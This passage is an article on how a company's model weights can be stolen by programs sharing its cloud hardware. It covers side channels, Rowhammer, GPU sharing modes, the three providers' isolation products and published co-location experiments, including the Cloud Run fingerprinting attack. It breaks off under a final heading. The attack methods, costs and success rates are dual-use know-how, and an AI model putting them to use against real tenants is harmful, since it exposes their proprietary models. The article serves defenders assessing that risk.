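# Protecting Models on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure from Theft by Programs on the Same Hardware

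## How a model sits in shared cloud hardware, and what isolation promises

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out computers. Few customers keep a whole machine busy, so a provider often runs the programs of several customers, or tenants, on the same hardware. Isolation means the hardware and software that keep tenants from reading or disturbing each other's work. For a company whose main asset is a machine-learning model, isolation also protects the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to an input.

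Suppose a company has trained a private language model to assess insurance claims. It rents a machine with one graphics chip (GPU) and answers customers' requests from there. A stranger with an ordinary account rents another GPU in the same chassis. The stranger has no password to the company's systems and no special privileges, only a co-resident process, meaning a program that runs on the same physical machine. Each GPU has its own compute units, caches and memory, but both use the machine's main memory, and traffic from one can slow the other down. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on a language model. The attacking program used only the slowdowns to estimate the length of each answer, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths (1 would be a perfect ordering). Answer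 lengths reveal far less than the model's weights would, but they leaked between two GPUs that had no direct link.

### The path of the weights

The weights begin as a file in the provider's storage service. The service keeps the file encrypted on disk, which protects the weights if someone steals the disk. When the company's serving program starts, it reads the file with valid credentials, and the decrypted weights arrive in main memory. The program then copies them into the GPU's own memory over PCIe, the connection between a processor and its expansion cards. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the weights as staying in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. The GPU reads them every time it processes an input and never changes them.

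The weights stay unencrypted while the model is in use. A GPU must read them at full speed, and Jain and colleagues argue that decrypting them on every access would take too much time. Encryption on disk therefore does not protect the weights at that point, and their protection depends on rules about who may read which memory.

Serving exposes a model more than training does. During training, the weights change constantly and usually sit in a few tightly managed clusters. Once the model is served, the weights stay fixed, often in many rented locations at once. A thief can therefore copy one percent of them each day and reread any part that came out garbled. Serving software also stores weights in large, regular blocks, which helps the thief. The company controls its own operating system and programs, but not the chassis, the wiring or the other customers on the same hardware.

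### What separates strangers on one machine

The basic unit of isolation is the process, a running program with its own view of memory. The processor translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations with a page table, a list that the operating system maintains and the program cannot edit. If the list has no entry for a physical location, the program has no address for it and so cannot request its contents. This makes page tables a target for attackers, because a single altered entry can expose another customer's memory.

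A container is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on the host, so a flaw in the kernel or in a privileged helper program can let code in one container reach all the others. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Several VMs can run on one physical machine under a hypervisor, the software that divides up the hardware and adds a second layer of memory address translation. VMs cost more to run than containers but provide a stronger boundary, so providers commonly use them to separate unrelated customers. How much hardware those customers share depends on the product.

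All these mechanisms control what a program may read, but they do not hide from it how long its own operations take. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that it can read several times faster than main memory. Processor cores often share the largest cache. When a victim's program loads data into that cache, it pushes other data out, and a neighbour can detect this by timing its own reads. Such a timing leak is a side channel, meaning that information escapes through a by-product of a computation rather than through its output. Page tables do not prevent this leak because the neighbour never reads the victim's memory.

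Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, point out that side-channel research developed around cryptographic keys, which are short and have a fixed length, while a neural network may have billions of parameters. A slow leak that is enough to steal a key is not enough to copy a large model, though it could still reveal something small, such as the number and sizes of the model's layers.

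Transient execution attacks use the cache together with a weakness in how processors enforce permissions. To save time, a processor runs some instructions before confirming that they should run. On some chips, it briefly computes on forbidden data and then discards the result, but this leaves a trace in the cache from which the attacker recovers the data. Unlike an ordinary cache attack, this can expose the contents of memory.

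Rowhammer is an attack on the memory cells themselves. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. A program that rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and flip bits there, even without permission to write to them. Whether a bit flips can also depend on the data in the surrounding cells, so flips can reveal information about that data as well as corrupt memory. The usual countermeasure is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the memory detect or repair flips. A common form repairs one flipped bit in a group and detects two, but three or more can go undetected.

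### Four ways to share a GPU

NVIDIA, the dominant maker of GPUs for machine learning, supports several kinds of sharing, and they come with very different promises.

In time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole chip. AWS's *Manage NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*, a guide to Amazon's container service, describes it as the simplest method, available on every NVIDIA machine type that AWS rents, with no memory or compute isolation between the programs. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* explains that the programs share one pool of GPU memory, so one of them can use up what the others need. The phrase "no memory isolation" does not make clear whether one program can also read another's data, which would be a breach. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* adds that there is no fault isolation either, so one program's crash may affect the rest.

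Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on the GPU at the same moment. *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service*, a guide for the container scheduler Kubernetes, recommends it for "cooperating workloads". According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, each program has a fully isolated address space on the GPU, but work from different programs may run on the same compute unit, and a fatal fault in one program takes down the others on that GPU. By default, MPS accepts only programs that belong to one user account. A multi-user mode lifts this restriction but removes isolation between users. NVIDIA warns administrators to enable it only where they can safely disregard that isolation, so a provider that used MPS to share a GPU among unrelated customers would be going against NVIDIA's advice.

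NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) lets administrators split one GPU into as many as seven slices, each with its own compute units and its own path through the memory system, including cache banks and memory controllers. Users can treat a slice like a physical GPU. AWS tells customers that a workload on one slice cannot affect a workload on another, and recommends MIG where several tenants share a chip. Both companies mostly talk about steady performance and preventing a crash in one slice from affecting the others. Taken literally, their promise also covers secrecy, because a program whose speed is never affected by its neighbour can learn nothing about that neighbour from timing.

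A virtual GPU is a GPU, or a share of one, that the hypervisor presents to a VM as a separate device. NVIDIA's software reserves a fixed portion of memory for each virtual GPU until the administrator destroys that virtual GPU. Virtual GPUs can take turns on the whole chip, occupy separate MIG slices or, on two recent GPU models, take turns within a slice. NVIDIA claims strong hardware isolation of memory and faults for time-sliced virtual GPUs but disclaims it for time-sliced containers. A customer who knows only that a GPU is "time-sliced" therefore knows little about how well it protects a model.

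### What a thief can take

Architecture theft means learning a network's layers and their sizes, but not its weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) notes in a report on securing model weights that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building. Its value to a thief depends on whether it was secret, so a company that fine-tunes a published model has no architecture to lose. A novel design is more valuable. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen design know-how can in some respects be worth more than any single model, because a thief with enough computing power, data and engineers can apply it to successive generations of models. However, their argument also covers training methods and data preparation, and a spy who learns the layer sizes of a served model learns little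 about either.

Knowing a model's architecture can also help an attacker steal its weights. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model stealing, describes attacks on weights as generally starting from a known architecture.

Partial weight theft means taking more than the model's architecture but less than all of its weights, such as a few complete layers or a few bits of every weight. The network does not work with parts missing, so the thief has to fill them in, for instance by training the missing values on the model's public answers. The value of a partial theft is hard to state in general, because a well-chosen fraction might save the thief much of the training, while a random one might be nearly useless.

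A thief who steals all of a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power. The thief can then use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, or fine-tune it for other purposes.

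RAND considers the size of frontier models, whose weights run to terabytes, an advantage for the defender because such a large copy is easier to notice and stop. This is persuasive if the copy leaves through the owner's network. A thief whose program runs on the same hardware, however, takes the weights through that hardware and sends them out over the thief's own connection. The owner can't monitor that connection, so the model's size protects it only by making the theft slower.

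A thief can steal from a model without sharing its hardware, by sending queries to its public interface and learning from the answers. Oliynyk and colleagues describe early attacks that recovered the exact parameters of simple models by solving equations, using one to four queries per parameter. A model with billions of parameters would require billions of queries, even if the method carried over. Most such attackers instead train a substitute to imitate the original's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies accused six firms based in China of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The substitute has its own weights, and better isolation between tenants would not prevent this kind of copying.

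Attacks that need physical access are a separate problem. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered weights from the electromagnetic emissions of an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for use outside data centres. The attackers held a probe close to the GPU and made about 15 million recordings over ten days. Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, which reconstructed a model without loss from traffic on the PCIe connection. A tenant who rents a machine over the internet cannot attach a probe to it, but someone who works in the data centre might be able to.

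### How long a copy takes

A simple division makes attacks on weights comparable:

time to copy = size of the weights / leak rate

The leak rate is the number of bytes of the victim's data that an attack recovers per second. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a covert channel, a hidden path over which two cooperating programs send data to each other. A fast covert channel proves that the two programs share a resource, but its speed may not indicate how fast an attacker could read a victim's data, because the victim does not cooperate.

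For reference, a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes (GB). A thief would need about 507 years to copy it at one byte per second, but only 16 seconds at one gigabyte per second. These are best cases for the thief, since they assume that the attack never pauses or makes errors, that the thief knows where the weights are stored, and that the provider does not move the victim to another machine during the attack.

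Many companies take an existing base model and train only an adapter, a small set of additional weights. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) describes the common method, LoRA. A layer's large weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, stays fixed. Training produces two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The layer then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. For this layer, the adapter has r(d + k) numbers, while W has dk. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 32, the adapter has 262,144 numbers and W has 16.8 million, so the adapter has one sixty-fourth as many.

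*MinT* (2026) reports a measured size of 264,310,274 bytes for a rank-32 adapter for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. That is about 3.3% of the 8.0 GB that the base weights need. At rank 1, the same design would take up roughly 8.3 megabytes (MB). An adapter of the same design for a larger model would be somewhat bigger.

| Leak rate | 16 GB reference model | 264 MB adapter | 8.3 MB adapter |
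|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte per second | 507 years | 8.4 years | 96 days |
| 1 kilobyte per second | 185 days | 3 days | 2.3 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 4.4 hours | 4.4 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 16 seconds | 0.3 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |

If the base model is public, the adapter holds everything private in the weights, and a thief can download the rest. Software can merge an adapter into the base weights so that it is no longer a small, separate object, but the merged copy serves only that adapter. Services with many customers therefore tend to keep one copy of the base model in memory with each customer's adapter beside it, as *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) describes. A leak far too slow to expose the reference model could still expose every adapter on such a server.

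### Eight assumptions

A company that serves a private model on shared hardware relies on eight assumptions. Published attacks tend to target one or two of them at a time.

1. A stranger cannot get placed beside a chosen victim. The provider's scheduler picks the machine, and a large provider has a great many of them.
2. A shared cache reveals nothing of value about a model. Some timing always leaks; the assumption is that it amounts to noise.
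3. Memory that a program may not read stays unread, even while the processor is working ahead of its own permission checks.
4. A GPU shared by turns shows and keeps nothing. The next program in line learns nothing from the timing of the turns and finds no leftover data in the chip's memory.
5. A hardware slice behaves like a separate GPU.
6. Memory keeps what was written to it. Page tables depend on this as much as weights do, since both are only bits in memory.
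7. A container holds its code in, despite the kernel and the helper programs that it shares with its neighbours.
8. An encrypted environment shuts everyone else out. Here the customer pays for confidential computing, a hardware-protected mode that is meant to keep a workload unreadable even to the host's own software, and so to the provider as well.

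## Which hardware AWS, Google and Azure let customers share

The product a victim rents determines which hardware, if any, a thief can share with them. On AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, virtual machines (VMs) of unrelated customers routinely run on the same server. All three have also sold fractions of a GPU, so unrelated customers' models can run on the same chip. The GPUs that serve the largest models are mostly rented as whole servers, so the customers who rent them share hardware with few or no others.

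### Ordinary virtual machines

AWS rents out VMs, which it calls instances, through a service named EC2. AWS (2024) describes the Nitro System as the platform beneath all modern EC2 instances. Nitro combines a small hypervisor with separate cards that handle networking and storage. The cards plug into the server's main board over PCIe, but AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes them as logically isolated from it. AWS's networking and storage code therefore runs on different processors from the customers' programs, which leaves less for an attacker to find in the hypervisor.

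When a customer starts an ordinary instance, Nitro reserves physical cores and memory for it until it leaves that server. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of an instance with eight cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, which no other customer can use during that time. Reserving whole cores matters because many cores can run two programs at once, which then share the core's small private caches, L1 and L2. According to AWS, most processor side-channel attacks to date relied on sharing a core in this way.

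AWS does acknowledge that some instance sizes share lines of the last and largest cache, usually L3, though "non-simultaneously". A timing leak is still possible because one customer's data can push another's out of the cache. A customer can avoid this by renting an instance large enough to fill all the cores that share an L3 cache. Nitro shows each instance which cores those are, so the customer can choose the right size. On a typical Intel server with two processors, an instance half the largest size fills one processor and has that processor's L3 cache to itself.

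AWS says its design removes the shared access that practical side-channel attacks require. This claim is reasonable for the L1 and L2 caches but too strong for L3. Nitro never gives two instances the same page of memory, but AWS does not say in that description whether neighbouring rows of cells on a memory chip can belong to different customers, which a Rowhammer attack between customers requires. In 2026 AWS added the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS (2026) presents as giving "formally verified" assurance that VMs stay isolated. A proof about the software's logic is valuable, but it does not by itself rule out leaks through a cache that two VMs share.

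Burstable instances, such as AWS's T3 type, cost less and are meant for programs that are idle much of the time. Two customers with burstable instances can use the same core, one after the other. Nitro clears the core's leftover state at each switch, and it may later move an instance to different cores. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts pricing* lists how many instances fit on each kind of server. A T3 server has 48 cores and holds up to 192 of the smallest instances. Each instance has two virtual processors, so 384 virtual processors share 96 hardware threads. These figures are for servers that one customer rents in full, but if AWS packs its shared T3 servers the same way, four customers could be taking turns on each core.

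Microsoft runs all Azure customers' code in VMs under its hypervisor, Hyper-V. Each server also has a privileged "root" VM that runs the host's own operating system. Customers' VMs have no direct access to the hardware, so the hypervisor passes their requests to the host. In Microsoft's description, an attacker must first get a VM onto the victim's server and then break the boundary between the two VMs. Microsoft guards against the first step with a placement algorithm that it calls nearly impossible to predict. For the second, it promises protection from "all known side channel attacks", but does not say in the same guide which caches two customers may share. HyperClear, Microsoft's 2018 response to a flaw in Intel processors, keeps two VMs from using one core at the same time, which brings Azure close to AWS in protecting the private caches. But a promise about known attacks is weaker protection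 than not sharing the hardware at all, because it may not hold for the next attack.

Google's VMs run on a modified version of KVM, a hypervisor that is part of Linux. On its GPU machines, Google Cloud defines a virtual processor as one hardware thread. Most of these machines' processors can run two programs at once on each core, one per thread. The definition alone does not establish who may use the core's other thread.

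### Functions and containers

In a serverless product, the customer supplies code and the provider decides which server runs it and how many copies to start. Many customers' programs may start and stop on one server within minutes, so the boundary between them has to add little overhead. Containers start quickly but share a kernel, and conventional VMs are slower to start.

AWS wrote Firecracker to provide the isolation of a VM with close to the overhead of a container. Firecracker creates "microVMs", which have only the simulated devices that a short-lived program needs. AWS reports that a microVM can start running a customer's code in as little as 125 milliseconds, with as little as 5 megabytes of memory overhead. AWS runs every environment of Lambda, its service for small functions, in a separate microVM with its own kernel, memory and file system. It does this for all three current forms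 of Lambda: functions that respond to events, functions that serve web requests, and microVMs that the customer starts and stops directly.

According to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*, an environment may remain after a request ends, keep its data for hours and handle later calls to the same version of the same function, but never another customer's calls. AWS suggests downloading a machine-learning model once and keeping it in the environment. The weights then stay on a server that other customers' functions may also be using, with the microVM's boundary between them.

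AWS also advertises Lambda as running on dedicated compute resources that are "never shared between functions, customers, or accounts". The word "dedicated" must refer to the microVM, because AWS's *Serverless and Containers* describes Firecracker as a layer above a physical server, and Firecracker would have no purpose if each function had its own server. Functions of different customers can still run on the same processor. Firecracker adds no defences of its own against leaks through the processor and depends on the host's kernel, the guest's kernel and the processor's updatable microcode.

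Fargate, AWS's service for running containers without managing servers, also uses Firecracker. AWS's *Fargate security considerations for Amazon ECS* states that a task (a group of containers that belong together) does not share processors, memory, temporary storage or network interfaces with other tasks, but it does not mention caches.

Google took a different approach with gVisor, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It published the code in 2018. When code in a container tries to open a file, for example, gVisor handles the request and makes only a narrow set of requests to the real kernel, which makes flaws in that kernel harder for an attacker to reach. Cloud Run, Google's container service, has used gVisor for its first-generation environment and small VMs for its second. Both protect the kernel, but neither controls whose data is in the processor's L3 cache.

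Microsoft separates container groups in Azure Container Instances with the same kind of virtualization it uses for VMs. Containers within a group can share a kernel, but they all belong to one customer's deployment. Microsoft's rule that all customer code runs under Hyper-V also covers its serverless functions. For a model owner, it matters more whether each customer's functions have their own VM, and the rule alone does not guarantee that.

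### Whole GPUs

A customer who rents a whole GPU normally gets it in pass-through mode, in which the hypervisor gives one VM direct use of the chip. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances* describes this for its machines with NVIDIA L4 chips. Nobody else's program runs on the GPU during the rental, which prevents leaks through time-slicing or between slices of the GPU, as long as the provider clears the chip before the next customer uses it.

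Customers may share the rest of the server. AWS sells G6 machines with up to eight L4 GPUs, and Google rents L4 and H100 GPUs in sets of one, two, four or eight. A customer who rents one GPU may therefore be on the same server as customers using the other seven. Google confirms that its G4 machines, which use NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, can share a server with other VMs when they have fewer than eight GPUs. It sets up the PCIe connections so that GPUs belonging to different VMs cannot communicate.

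Blocking communication between GPUs prevents one from reading another's memory over PCIe, but they still compete for the server's main memory. The timing attack on answer lengths in the previous section relied on that competition, so Google's path isolation may not stop it.

The largest models mostly don't share a machine with other customers' programs. Google rents B200 and H200 GPUs only in sets of eight, which is how NVIDIA's server design groups them. A company that needs all 1,440 gigabytes of GPU memory on a B200 machine leaves none for another customer. The models that end up sharing a machine are those that fit on one GPU, including many of the fine-tuned models that smaller companies consider their main asset.

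### Fractions of a GPU

AWS rented EC2 GPUs only whole until July 2025, when it introduced the G6f machines. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025) describes them as its first with GPU partitioning. The smallest has one-eighth of an L4 chip and 3 gigabytes of GPU memory. AWS's *Amazon AppStream 2.0 adds support for fractional GPU instances* (2025) attributes the savings from fractional GPUs to "shared GPU capacity". AWS does not explicitly state in either announcement that other customers may use the rest of the chip, but renting out such small pieces would make little commercial sense otherwise.

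AWS also does not specify which kind of virtual GPU it uses, though the choice of chip narrows it down. According to NVIDIA's *Overview* of its virtual GPU software, only some chips can be divided into separate Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) slices, and the L4 used in G6f machines is not one of them. If AWS uses NVIDIA's standard software, as its "vGPU" label and driver requirements suggest, different customers on a G6f chip take turns on the same compute units while each keeps a reserved part of the memory. NVIDIA recommends turn-taking where customers do not need strict isolation of compute, and MIG where several tenants share a GPU. AWS's fractional machines therefore appear to use the design with weaker isolation.

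A G6f customer shares the processor as well. The smallest G6f instance has two virtual processors, or one core, so it cannot fill a group of cores that share an L3 cache. It therefore lacks the protection available on larger instances.

Google sells fractions of a GPU only on its G4 machines. It announced a preview in March 2026 and made the fractional machines generally available later that spring. A customer can rent one-eighth, one-quarter or one-half of an RTX PRO 6000, with 12, 24 or 48 gigabytes of GPU memory. Google, too, says that it uses NVIDIA's virtual GPU technology but doesn't say which mode. The chip supports MIG, but only up to four slices, so when it is fully rented, some customers renting an eighth must share a slice and take turns using it. The quarter and half sizes could use either separate slices or turn-taking.

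Google says the fractions of a GPU are separated because each virtual GPU belongs to a separate VM. On the same machines, a customer can also use MIG to split a whole GPU inside a single VM. Google calls those slices fully isolated, but says this setup "doesn't offer multi-tenant security isolation". So Google relies on the VM boundary to separate customers, however the GPU is divided. That boundary controls access to memory, but it cannot hide from one customer how long another keeps the compute units busy.

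Azure offered fractional GPUs before AWS and Google introduced their current ones. The smallest of its NVads A10 v5 machines, which Microsoft introduced in 2022, has one-sixth of an NVIDIA A10, including 4 gigabytes of its memory. The A10 doesn't have MIG either, so its virtual GPUs take turns running.

The 16-gigabyte reference model from the previous section would not fit in the smallest fraction on any of the three clouds, but it would fit in a quarter of Google's G4 chip, with room left for the working memory of a conversation. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, it would take about 4 gigabytes and fit in Google's smallest fraction.

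### Sharing that customers arrange themselves

In an ordinary Kubernetes cluster, cloud providers do not use GPU time-slicing or MPS to share a GPU between customers. A customer rents a machine with a whole GPU, installs the software and decides which of its own programs share it. If the programs all belong to one company, the lack of memory isolation is mostly a reliability problem.

Sharing a rented machine becomes a security problem when the company renting it has customers of its own. A start-up might rent eight GPUs and use them to host models for dozens of other firms. AWS or Google treats the start-up as one tenant and isolates the machine only as a whole. The firms inside are strangers to each other, separated only by whatever protections the start-up chose, and they may not know what those are.

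AWS Lambda Managed Instances runs functions on machines in the customer's own account, and AWS's *Security and permissions* advises customers to separate their workloads by trust level. Standard Lambda has a tenant isolation mode for customers who build services for others. It processes each end customer's requests in a separate environment.

Managed machine-learning services, such as Amazon SageMaker and its Google and Microsoft counterparts, fall between the two. The provider runs the serving software, but the customer often still chooses a machine type, much as with an ordinary VM. The machine type indicates which hardware the model might share with neighbours, but there may be further sharing inside the machine, for instance if the provider loads several customers' models into one program. Customers of services that charge by the request can't see even the machine type, and have to ask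 the provider whether anyone else's model or code runs in the same VM.

The table summarises where the providers themselves can bring strangers together. "Open" means that the documentation discussed above does not settle the point.

| Provider | Service type | What strangers may share | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Ordinary VM | Server, and L3 cache at some sizes | Nitro hypervisor, reserved cores and memory |
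| AWS | Burstable VM | Server and L3 cache; cores in turn | Nitro hypervisor, clearing at each switch |
| AWS | Lambda and Fargate | Server; caches open | Firecracker microVM |
| AWS | Whole L4 GPU (G6) | Server, if the VM does not fill it | Pass-through and Nitro hypervisor |
| AWS | Fractional L4 GPU (G6f) | Server and GPU, apparently in turns | Virtual GPU and Nitro hypervisor |
| Google | Ordinary VM | Server; use of a core's second thread open | KVM hypervisor |
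| Google | Cloud Run | Server; caches open | gVisor or small VM |
| Google | One to four whole GPUs (G4) | Server | VM and separate PCIe paths |
| Google | Fractional GPU (G4) | Server and GPU; mode open | Virtual GPU and VM |
| Azure | Ordinary VM | Server; L3 cache open | Hyper-V |
| Azure | Container Instances | Server; caches open | Hyper-V around each container group |
| Azure | Fractional A10 GPU | Server and GPU, in turns | Virtual GPU and Hyper-V |
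| All three | Managed machine learning | Depends on machine type; sharing inside the VM open | Depends on the service |

### Paying to be alone

AWS customers can avoid sharing servers with other customers by renting Dedicated Instances. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances* gives the price as the normal instance fee plus $2 per hour for each region in which the customer runs at least one, however many it runs there. This surcharge comes to about $1,460 a month per region, which is trivial for a large fleet but steep for a small one. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*, a third-party listing from April 2026, puts a machine with eight H100 GPUs at $55.04 per hour, so the surcharge would add less than 4%. Vantage's *g6f.large* lists the smallest G6f machine at $0.202 per hour, about a tenth of the surcharge.

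A Dedicated Host is a whole physical server that a customer rents by the second. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Host pricing and billing* (2025) explains that the price depends on the instance family and region, not on how much of the server the customer uses. The customer can see the server's cores and choose where each instance runs, which helps with software licences. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts* states that there are no security or physical differences between Dedicated Hosts and Dedicated Instances, so a customer who only wants to avoid sharing a server with other customers can buy the simpler Dedicated Instances. A Dedicated Host could even be less private, because its owner may share capacity with other AWS accounts, which Dedicated Instances do not allow.

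Azure also offers dedicated hosts, as well as "isolated" VM sizes, for which Microsoft guarantees that the VM runs alone on its server. Microsoft currently lists 16 isolated sizes, all general, compute or memory machines without GPUs. It will withdraw the guarantee from four of them on March 31, 2027, because isolated sizes last only as long as their generation of hardware. An owner who relies on an isolated size therefore has to plan to move the model. Google's equivalent of a dedicated host is the sole-tenant node.

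All these products keep other customers' programs off the server, which prevents those programs from attacking through a shared cache, neighbouring memory rows or a shared GPU. The products don't change the provider's own software or the infrastructure outside the server. Microsoft notes that its dedicated hosts use the same network and storage systems as other machines. The products also don't protect against programs that the customer itself lets in, so a company that runs its users' code beside its model on a dedicated server is still exposed to attacks from that code.

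Bare metal goes further by removing the provider's hypervisor, so a flaw in the hypervisor no longer exposes the model. AWS gives customers of its bare-metal instances direct access to the server, although the Nitro cards remain attached. The previous customer had the same access, so the provider has to restore the server properly between rentals. Bare metal need not be expensive. Holori's *AWS g5g.metal Price* listed a bare-metal server with two older T4G GPUs at $2.744 per hour in June 2026.

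Google offers its top machine, the A4X Max, only as bare metal, without a Google hypervisor. But NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, still links the machine's four GB300 GPUs to those in 17 other machines, forming a group of 72. Google allocates these machines in physically close blocks but does not say in its description of them whether one customer always holds the whole group. A model owner who rents fewer than 18 machines would need to know that before treating the group as private.

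## Getting placed beside a victim: the Google Cloud Run experiments

Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Azure cannot choose to share a server with a particular company, because the provider's scheduler picks the machine. An attacker who wants to spy on a particular company must therefore get a program onto the server that company is using, which researchers call co-location, and then check that it worked. Researchers have done both on several clouds since 2009, for less than $30 per attempt.

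### Early studies of Amazon, Google and Azure

In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) mapped Amazon's EC2, which then offered five types of Linux VM. VMs of the same type in the same zone had similar internal network addresses, so the researchers could work out from a target's address which type of VM to rent and in which zone. They could also use network tests to check whether two VMs were on the same server.

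The researchers first tried brute force. They launched 1,785 VMs over 18 days and landed beside 141 of the 1,686 public web servers they checked, or 8.4%. Launching VMs soon after the victim started worked much better, because EC2 tended to put VMs that started at about the same time on the same physical servers. When the researchers launched 20 VMs within minutes of a victim's start, they landed beside it in 12 of 30 trials (40%), for a few dollars. In a further experiment, the success rate was about the same two days after the victims' launch.

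After several rounds of launches, the researchers failed to get onto the same machine as one commercial demonstration server, and suspected that the machine had no room left. They also assumed that VMs of the largest types each had a machine to themselves. As a remedy, they proposed letting customers pay for a machine that they share with no one else, which all three providers now offer.

By 2015 the providers had moved customers onto private virtual networks, which hid the internal addresses and made the old tests useless. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used a memory test instead. One of the researchers' VMs slowed down access to main memory, and any other VM on the same server could measure the slowdown. The researchers ran at least 190 trials on each of EC2, Google Compute Engine and Azure, mostly with small VM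 types and always with their own accounts as both attacker and victim.

They compared the results with a provider that places VMs at random. If *v* of its *N* servers each hold a victim and the attacker launches *a* VMs, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − *v*/*N*)^*a*

If programs are placed at random on 1,000 servers, the chance that at least one of 20 attackers lands beside one of 20 victims is 33%. On EC2, the researchers succeeded in 88% of such trials when they launched the attackers a few minutes after the victims, and in all of them when they waited about four hours. On Azure, when they launched ten attackers together with ten victims, at least one attacker landed beside a victim practically every time, compared with 10% under random placement. Attackers could also land beside victims that had been running for 16 or 32 hours. A trial cost between $0.14 and about $8.

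These rates count a match with any of the victims as a success, so they overstate the danger to a single VM. In the EC2 trials with 20 VMs on each side and an hour's delay, an average of 3.57 attacker-victim pairs shared a server. Varadarajan and colleagues never saw more than two of their VMs on one EC2 server, so each victim had about an 18% chance of sharing a server with an attacker. The higher rates may still be the relevant ones for a company that runs 20 copies of its model, because every copy has the same weights and a thief needs to reach only one.

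### Recognising a shared server on Cloud Run

*Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an inexpensive way to tell which containers on Google's Cloud Run are on the same server. These containers come and go with demand, which seems to make Cloud Run a harder target.

The researchers recognised a server by when it last started. Any program can read a counter in the server's processor that starts at zero when the server starts and rises at a fixed rate. Dividing the count by the rate gives the time since start-up. Few servers in a data centre start in the same second, so the start time and processor model together work as a fingerprint. gVisor, the substitute kernel in Cloud Run's first-generation environment, hides most information about the host, but it did not stop programs from reading this counter.

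To test the fingerprints, the researchers launched 800 containers at a time in three American data centres and used a covert channel to confirm which ones shared a server. They tested the containers in groups, which took one to two minutes and cost $1 to $3. Testing every pair would have taken almost nine hours and cost about $645. The fingerprints identified shared servers perfectly in 14 of 15 experiments and almost perfectly in the other.

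Cloud Run's second-generation environment runs containers in small VMs, which hide the server's start time. But the counter still runs at the server's own rate, which differs slightly from machine to machine. Fingerprints based on this rate identified servers less precisely than those based on start time, and on average two servers shared the same fingerprint.

Zhao and colleagues used the fingerprints to see where Google placed their containers. One launch of 800 containers landed on 75 servers. Later launches from the same account mostly returned to those servers, while Google gave other accounts different ones. But when a service came under heavy demand, Cloud Run spread the service's new containers over additional servers. An attacker can create that demand by repeatedly launching its own containers.

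The researchers then tried to reach victim containers in two other accounts, which they also controlled. In a simple launch, they started 4,800 containers without using what they had learned. In a targeted launch, they triggered the spreading behaviour by starting 800 containers for each of six services, and did this six times. The table gives the share of the victim's containers that shared a server with an attacker container, for the first and second victim accounts.

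| Data centre | Servers found | Simple launch | Targeted launch | Targeted launch, small VMs | Cost of a targeted launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | 474 | 0% and 0% | 97.7% and 99.7% | 87.3% and 88.7% | $24 |
| us-central1 | 1,702 | 0% and 81.0% | 61.3% and 90.0% | 40.7% and 75.3% | $23 |
| us-west1 | 199 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 100% | 96.0% and 97.3% | $27 |

The simple launch worked only where the attacker's usual servers happened to overlap with the victim's, and it reached no victim containers in four of six cases. The targeted launch reached at least one victim container every time. In the largest data centre, the attacker was present on 904 servers at once.

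The cost is somewhat misleading because it assumes an established account. Cloud providers often restrict new accounts, for example to ten containers per service, and raise the limit only after months of steady use. That would slow an attacker who needs a new account, but not one who has prepared in advance or buys access to an old account.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in August 2023. Google classified the findings as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team. Zhao and colleagues suggest hiding the counter's true value and rate. Modern processors can do this for VMs without slowing them down, but under gVisor every reading would have to go through the kernel, which would hurt programs that need precise time. Hiding the counter would remove the attacker's easiest way of studying placement, but it wouldn't change where programs are placed. A provider could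 also change its scheduler to make co-location less likely.

Fixing one scheduler may not be enough, because *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) describes a general method for getting placed beside a victim on different serverless clouds. The attacker looks for exploitable patterns in how a scheduler places functions, such as a preference for servers that already hold the packages a function needs, and builds a launch strategy around them.

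### Picking out the victim in a noisy cache

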